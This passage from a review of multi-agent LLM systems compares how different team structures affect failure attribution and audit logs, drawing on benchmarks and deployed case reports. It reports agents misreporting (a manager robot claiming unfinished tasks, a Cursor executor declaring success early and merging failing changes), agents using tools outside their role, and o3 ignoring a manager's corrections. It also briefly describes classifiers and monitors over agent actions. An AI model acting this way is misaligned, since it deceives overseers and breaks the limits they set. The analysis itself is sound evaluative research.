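One reason is that the Magentic-One runs are longer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 51.6 turns for the natural Magentic-One runs, with the decisive error about 16 turns in. The CaptainAgent runs have only 5 to 10 steps, according to *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Even among the injected Magentic-One runs, BLADE's accuracy fell from 78.8% on runs with four to seven agent steps to 56.1% on longer ones.

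Injected errors are also easier to recognise than natural ones. Everything before the injection comes from a successful run, so the first step that looks wrong is usually the injected error. A run that fails naturally may contain several small mistakes that the agents later corrected or that didn't affect the outcome.

The pipeline's two scores are identical, probably because of its structure. If each agent in MetaGPT acts once, identifying the agent also identifies the step. In the natural Magentic-One runs, BLADE identified the right agent but the wrong step more than a quarter of the time. A fixed sequence of jobs thus makes the faulty step easier to find once the agent is known, even if the agent is no easier to find.

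A proper test would give centralised, hierarchical and peer groups the same tasks and model, inject the same errors, and compare runs of similar length. None of these benchmarks does this. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes Who&When as small, with limited variety in its agents and tasks.

### What each form leaves on record

Without such a test, we can only compare the forms by the records each would normally produce. The table below is based on reasoning about their design and contains no measurements.

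| Form | Easy to find | Easily lost |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | All assignments and results, in one log | How a worker reached its result |
| Hierarchical | The orders and reports at each level | Which level changed an instruction |
| Heterarchical | Bids, refusals and awards | Why an agent bid or declined |
| Holonic | Accepted tasks and reported failures | Repairs that succeeded locally |
| Decentralised | What each agent said | When the group settled a decision |
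| Independent | Who produced each part | Whether anyone was responsible for a gap |

An orchestrator's log is compact because workers send the orchestrator only their conclusions. If the industry agent returns only a total and that total is wrong, the log shows which agent supplied it but not which column the agent added up. Saving every worker's full trace would fix this but make the record much longer. LangGraph's checkpoints save the shared state between steps, but they include a worker's reasoning only if the developer stores it.

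Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a second record of each instruction in a ledger. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs with an injected step, that step was the only one that didn't match the ledger. They removed the ledger before testing because it showed which step had been injected, and studies that left it in may report accuracy that is too high. An auditor could compare messages with a ledger to detect one that somebody had altered on the way, but not an instruction that was wrong from the start, because the ledger would contain the same mistake.

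Each layer adds a place where an instruction can change. The chief editor might ask for "all relevant patents", the technical editor might pass this on as "recent patents", and the patent agent might search only the last two years. Each step could be defended as a reasonable reading of the orders given. An auditor has to judge every handoff between the original order and the mistake, so each extra layer adds a chance of blaming the wrong agent. Layers can also make the cause easier to trace if each editor signs off a separate part of the work, because the auditor may then be able to rule out a whole branch at once.

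Bidding leaves a clearer record of responsibility than conversation does, because awards and refusals show which agent accepted a job and which agents declined it. In a free discussion, each agent may assume that another has taken on a task such as a patent search. Reconstructing the decision then requires every agent's messages in order, along with what each agent had seen when it wrote them. TraceElephant, the benchmark presented in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, records what each agent saw at every step.

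Failures are harder to trace when the agents belong to different organisations. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe final records that nobody could link back to the instruction that had authorised the action. They also point out that when an agent falsely claims a document is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether it was mistaken or lying without logs of what each agent did. A developer can collect those logs from a peer group within one company, but a buyer usually has no right to see the seller's logs.

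A group of any form can reduce these gaps by labelling each decision with its source. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose this, and Wang and colleagues' simulated factory, DESBench, does it. The labels show who made each decision, which removes much of the blurring between layers, but someone still has to read the evidence behind a decision to judge whether it was sensible.

### Comparing runs and mining logs

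InconLens, by Yan and colleagues, is one of two recent systems designed to make records easier to use. It is for centralised groups whose results vary between identical runs. It displays several runs together and aligns them by "information nodes", which are points where the group has gathered enough information to move on. In the battery report, one node might be "has the list of patents" and another "has the market total". Two runs can reach the same node differently, perhaps through a web search in one and a database in the other.

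A developer first sees which runs succeeded, then finds the node where the failed ones differ, and then opens the original log to see what the agents did there. If four runs have a market total of 80 billion dollars and the fifth has 8 billion, the developer can start looking for the cause at that node instead of reading five complete logs.

Yan and colleagues based the tool's design on six months of regular meetings with five developers, and evaluated it with a case study and expert interviews. The interviews support their claim that developers find the tool useful. Yan and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of developers using the tool with that of developers reading ordinary logs, or test it on groups of peer agents. It may suit these groups less well, because it looks for milestones that recur across runs, and a group that divides the work differently each time may have few. It will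 also miss an error that occurs in every run, since the runs will not differ at that point.

*LAMAS* (Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers write down a group's positions, permissions and communication routes before it runs. Each position has a supervising agent that enforces its rules and a separate member agent, such as a language model, that does the work. The system then applies process mining, which businesses use to reconstruct from time-stamped event records how work actually flows.

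Comparing the mined organisation with the declared one could show, for example, that the chief editor regularly gives orders directly to the patent agent, although the plan routes them through the technical editor. The group would then be centralised in practice despite its hierarchical design. This comparison would also help researchers, who often label a system by its design without checking that the agents followed it.

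Dellen and colleagues describe the architecture and model its operation formally, but report no experiment. Process mining should be good at finding a skipped approval or an unauthorised route, but it would not detect a wrong sum sent by the correct route. LAMAS would also let a group change its own organisation while running, so an auditor would need to know which version of the rules applied when each decision was made.

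## Reports from deployed and pilot systems

Developers of agent teams for practical work sometimes publish accounts of how they organised a team, what failed and what they changed. These accounts often cover longer jobs and larger teams than the experiments do, but the developers usually changed several things at once.

### A manager that did not act on bad news

The case closest to an experiment is a simulated hospital. In *From MAS to MARS*, Bai, Ding and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play a manager robot and three robots under it. One guided staff to patients' rooms, another collected the staff's names and specialties, and the third displayed the team's details. Each of the three had a tool that only it was allowed to use, and the manager had none. The tools returned scripted results, and no physical robots were used. The team was centralised, since it had a single layer of workers under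 the manager, although Bai and colleagues call it hierarchical.

In the script, the healthcare worker assigned to a patient is unavailable. The navigation robot should tell the manager, and the manager should arrange an alternative or call a human supervisor. In the first version, built in the CrewAI framework, the manager never did either. The researchers scored each run on seven criteria, such as correct delegation and honest reporting. Written guidance on roles, tools and recovery raised the average score from 45% to 73%, but the score for handling problems stayed at zero.

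In all ten runs examined, five with the guidance and five without, a robot used another robot's tool. In eight, the manager did a subordinate's job or handed over its own, which would count as disobeying a role in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. In two, the manager reported finishing a task it had not done.

The researchers then rebuilt the team in AutoGen. Their code gave the manager a turn after every task, and a setting made each robot interpret its tool's result before reporting back. Over 20 runs the average score was 89%, and the score for handling problems was 90%. The manager still failed completely in two runs, where it delegated nothing and invented the whole workflow.

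Bai and colleagues credit the new communication rules with most of the improvement but accept that the change of framework may explain some of it. Running AutoGen without the forced turn would have separated the two effects. Their explanation is plausible, at least for problem handling, because the new code makes the manager respond at the point where it had previously done nothing, even when instructed to respond.

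They also ran the redesigned team with o3, a reasoning model. The table gives how many of the 20 runs with each model showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drew on another robot's abilities to solve a problem | 1 | 10 |
| Called a human when stuck | 5 | 13 |
| Ignored the manager's corrections | 0 | 9 |
| Claimed something the tool results did not support | 2 | 11 |
| Repeated tasks without giving a reason | 1 | 20 |

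The reasoning model planned better and asked for help more often, but it also disobeyed more. Both models are now old, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. They still suggest that developers should retest a team's coordination after upgrading the model.

### Three business pilots

*LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three pilots for British organisations. It was written by Renney, Nethercott and colleagues, most of whom work for Kaze, the consultancy that built the systems.

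In the telecommunications pilot, security analysts ask a chatbot about software vulnerabilities. A coordinator sends each question to an agent that searches threat reports, an agent that queries a database of severity scores, or both. The heritage pilot has a similar coordinator, with specialist agents for the organisation's datasets, because each site recorded its assets differently. In the utilities pilot, agents sort customers' emails, look up records and policies, and draft replies from templates. Renney and colleagues call the utilities system hierarchical, but it works mostly as a fixed pipeline, with staff checking the results.

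The evidence from the telecommunications pilot consists of favourable comments from the people who tried it. In the heritage pilot, ten senior staff used the system for a month, and 61% of the feedback was rated positive by a program that classifies comments by their wording. Some answers cited only part of the relevant material. Renney and colleagues attribute this to noisy searches and out-of-date indexes. If they are right, the fault lies more in the specialists' tools than in the coordination.

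The utilities pilot has the best figures. Three senior staff judged the system's replies to 24 real emails. The system sorted all the emails correctly, and its drafts averaged about 4 out of 5 for clarity and safety and more than 3 for correctness, usefulness and grounding in the sources. The staff disagreed considerably, with average safety ratings ranging from 3.3 to 5.0.

The system produced about five drafts a minute at £0.05 each, while the company estimated that its staff wrote three emails a minute at £0.33 each. But a member of staff still has to refine each draft. If that takes a third as long as writing the email, it adds £0.11 and raises the cost of each email from about a seventh of the manual cost to about half.

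Renney and colleagues recommend a coordinator with one specialist per dataset when information is scattered, and a layered pipeline when a business needs predictable steps and approvals. The advice is sensible, but they did not try both designs on the same job. They also report that in the telecommunications and heritage pilots, the coordinator's choice of route varied and keeping full traces for audit added to the cost. A fixed pipeline avoids the variation in routes because every email takes a known path.

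### Teaching a lead agent to delegate

Anthropic's research system was hierarchical from the start, with a lead agent directing subagents, but it still coordinated badly at first. The lead agent gave vague instructions that led subagents to duplicate searches, and it sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. Agents also distracted one another with too many updates.

Anthropic kept the same organisation of agents but rewrote the prompts. The lead agent must now give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. The prompts also set rules for effort: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Anthropic doesn't report scores from before and after these changes.

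Anthropic reports that its multi-agent system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. The system did especially well on questions that divide easily, such as naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public web-browsing benchmark, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

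Much of the gain may therefore come from using more compute, which a single agent could also do by making several attempts. Kim and colleagues' centralised groups also took extra turns but did no better than a single agent on a similar web benchmark. The results probably differ because of the questions. A search for hundreds of board members is easy to divide among agents, whereas each step in a search for one obscure fact often depends on the previous clue.

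The lead also has to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it can continue, and cannot redirect one that has gone off course. If each of five subagents has a 10% chance of getting stuck on a slow search, 41% of batches will be late. Anthropic expects that letting agents run without waiting would help but would make it harder to combine results and keep every agent's information consistent.

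### From equal peers to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several ways of organising its agents in turn on one project, building a web browser from scratch. This makes its account the most informative of the developers' reports. It appears in two posts by Lin from early 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and the more detailed *Towards self-driving codebases*.

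| Organisation | What went wrong | What Cursor changed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal peers who claimed tasks in a shared file | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, and avoided hard tasks | Gave agents separate roles |
| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up each cycle, and the plan could not adapt | Let the executor plan continuously, and later dropped the judge |
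| One continuous executor with workers | The executor stopped agents, did the work itself and declared success too early | Separated planning from coding, and allowed many planners |
| Planners, subplanners and workers | Small errors and occasional conflicts | Kept this design |

The peers failed for two reasons. First, Cursor used a lock, which lets only one agent change the file at a time, to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so the others spent most of their time waiting. This was a software problem, and a version without locks reduced it. Second, even without locks, the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole. This has more to do with the organisation, although Cursor reports no measurement of it.

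In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and can delegate parts of it to subplanners, which can delegate in turn. Workers take tasks, edit their own copies of the code and never communicate with one another. Each worker returns one report, including any concerns and departures from the plan. The design is hierarchical because subplanners make their own decisions about the work below them. The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour.

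Cursor also tried an integrator, a central agent that checked and merged all the workers' output, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At 1,000 commits an hour, an integrator would have 3.6 seconds for each. The simple error model, which favours a central checker, does not account for time. Requiring every commit to be free of errors also failed, because one typing mistake could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor found it better to accept a small, steady error rate, and Lin suggests a clean-up pass before release.

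The hierarchy's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. Cursor started with Claude Opus 4.5, moved to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, and later chose a different model for each role. It also rewrote the prompts during the project, and Lin thinks they mattered more than the models or the software around them. The posts don't describe a second trial of equal peers with the later models and prompts. The structure of the code also made a difference, because a later run that split the browser into self-contained packages had several times the throughput.

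Anthropic's experiments are consistent with Cursor's experience. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Cursor's workers are close to tools in this sense, since each receives a task and returns a report.

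### Proving a theorem with dozens of agents, then a thousand

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The job took 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work.

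Anthropic's remedy was a better shared record. Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University, keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement, and others could use the graph to find pieces that were ready to prove. Cursor addressed similar confusion by adding planners. Both changes gave each agent a well-defined piece of work, which may matter more than whether that work comes from a planner or a graph.

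In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with one lead and 999 helpers. It had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing the work. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and all the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. They reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long.

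The main failure Martin reports was a shortage of hardware resources. When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine removed that limit.

The comparison with September cannot show that a lead with helpers is better than a shared graph, because the November team also had a newer model, at least ten times as many agents, and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier proof to start from. The lead may also have had less control in practice than the description suggests, since helpers could claim tasks in the database. Finding out who allocated the work would require comparing the tasks the lead assigned with those the helpers claimed.

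Other large projects have also succeeded. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler capable of building the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. These projects show that large teams of agents can finish hard work, but they don't show that teams organised differently would have failed.

Software can also check much of the work on proofs and compilers, which is unusual. Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter how convincing it looks, so in the simple error model its detection rate is close to 100% and it does almost no damage. A thousand agents researching solid-state batteries would have no such checker, and their mistakes could easily reach the final report.

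### Why a success story is weak evidence about organisation

None of these developers ran the old and new organisations side by side with everything else the same. Over a project lasting months, models improve and developers learn to write better prompts, so the last design they try has an advantage over the first. Partly correcting for this would take little effort. Cursor could run its equal peers again for a day with the final models and instructions, and Bai and colleagues could repeat their 20 runs without the forced turn.

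Selective publication is harder to correct. Anthropic sells models, Cursor sells a coding tool and Kaze sells consultancy, so all three have a reason to publish successes. Cursor was open about its failed designs, but it described them in an account that ends in success. A company that spent three months on planners and workers and then went back to a single agent might never write about it.

The browser shows why outside checks matter. Lin wrote that agents were making real progress on a codebase of more than a million lines. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) pointed to failed automated builds, dozens of reported compiler errors and changes that Cursor's system had merged despite failing tests. Some of this is consistent with Cursor's decision to tolerate errors, and its engineer later said the company never meant the browser for production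 use. Still, someone who read only Lin's post would probably have overestimated how well the browser worked.

*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) provides a rough version of the missing baseline. It describes a person who, soon after Cursor's project, directed a single agent for three days and got a 20,000-line browser that displays web pages. This result makes the number of lines a poor measure of what Cursor's team achieved. It doesn't show that the team was unnecessary, because the two projects differed in scope and a human directed this one throughout.

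### What long runs reveal

Case reports are most useful for problems that a short benchmark cannot produce. Cursor's agents drifted from their goals over days, and the company still relied on periodic fresh starts when it published its first post. After it limited the agents' memory use, the disk became the bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling the same code at once. An experimenter who saw only the slow progress might have attributed it to how the agents were organised.

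Customers use Anthropic's research system at all hours, so some agents are always partway through a job when engineers update the software. Anthropic runs the old and new versions side by side and moves traffic across gradually. If an agent hits an error, the system resumes from where the agent stopped instead of starting again. Telling an agent that a tool is failing, so that it can find another way, also worked surprisingly well. This local repair did not require a change to the hierarchy.

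The reports also describe what people still do. Anthropic's testers noticed that early agents preferred low-quality, search-optimised websites to academic papers, a problem the automated tests had missed. When users complained that agents could not find obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell why until they added full tracing. In the 11-day Fermat run, people occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement, but according to Anthropic's technical report, they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

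By November even the priorities came from the agents, and much of the supervision was automatic. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards, and the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. With 1,000 agents working at once, no person could have read every action as it happened.
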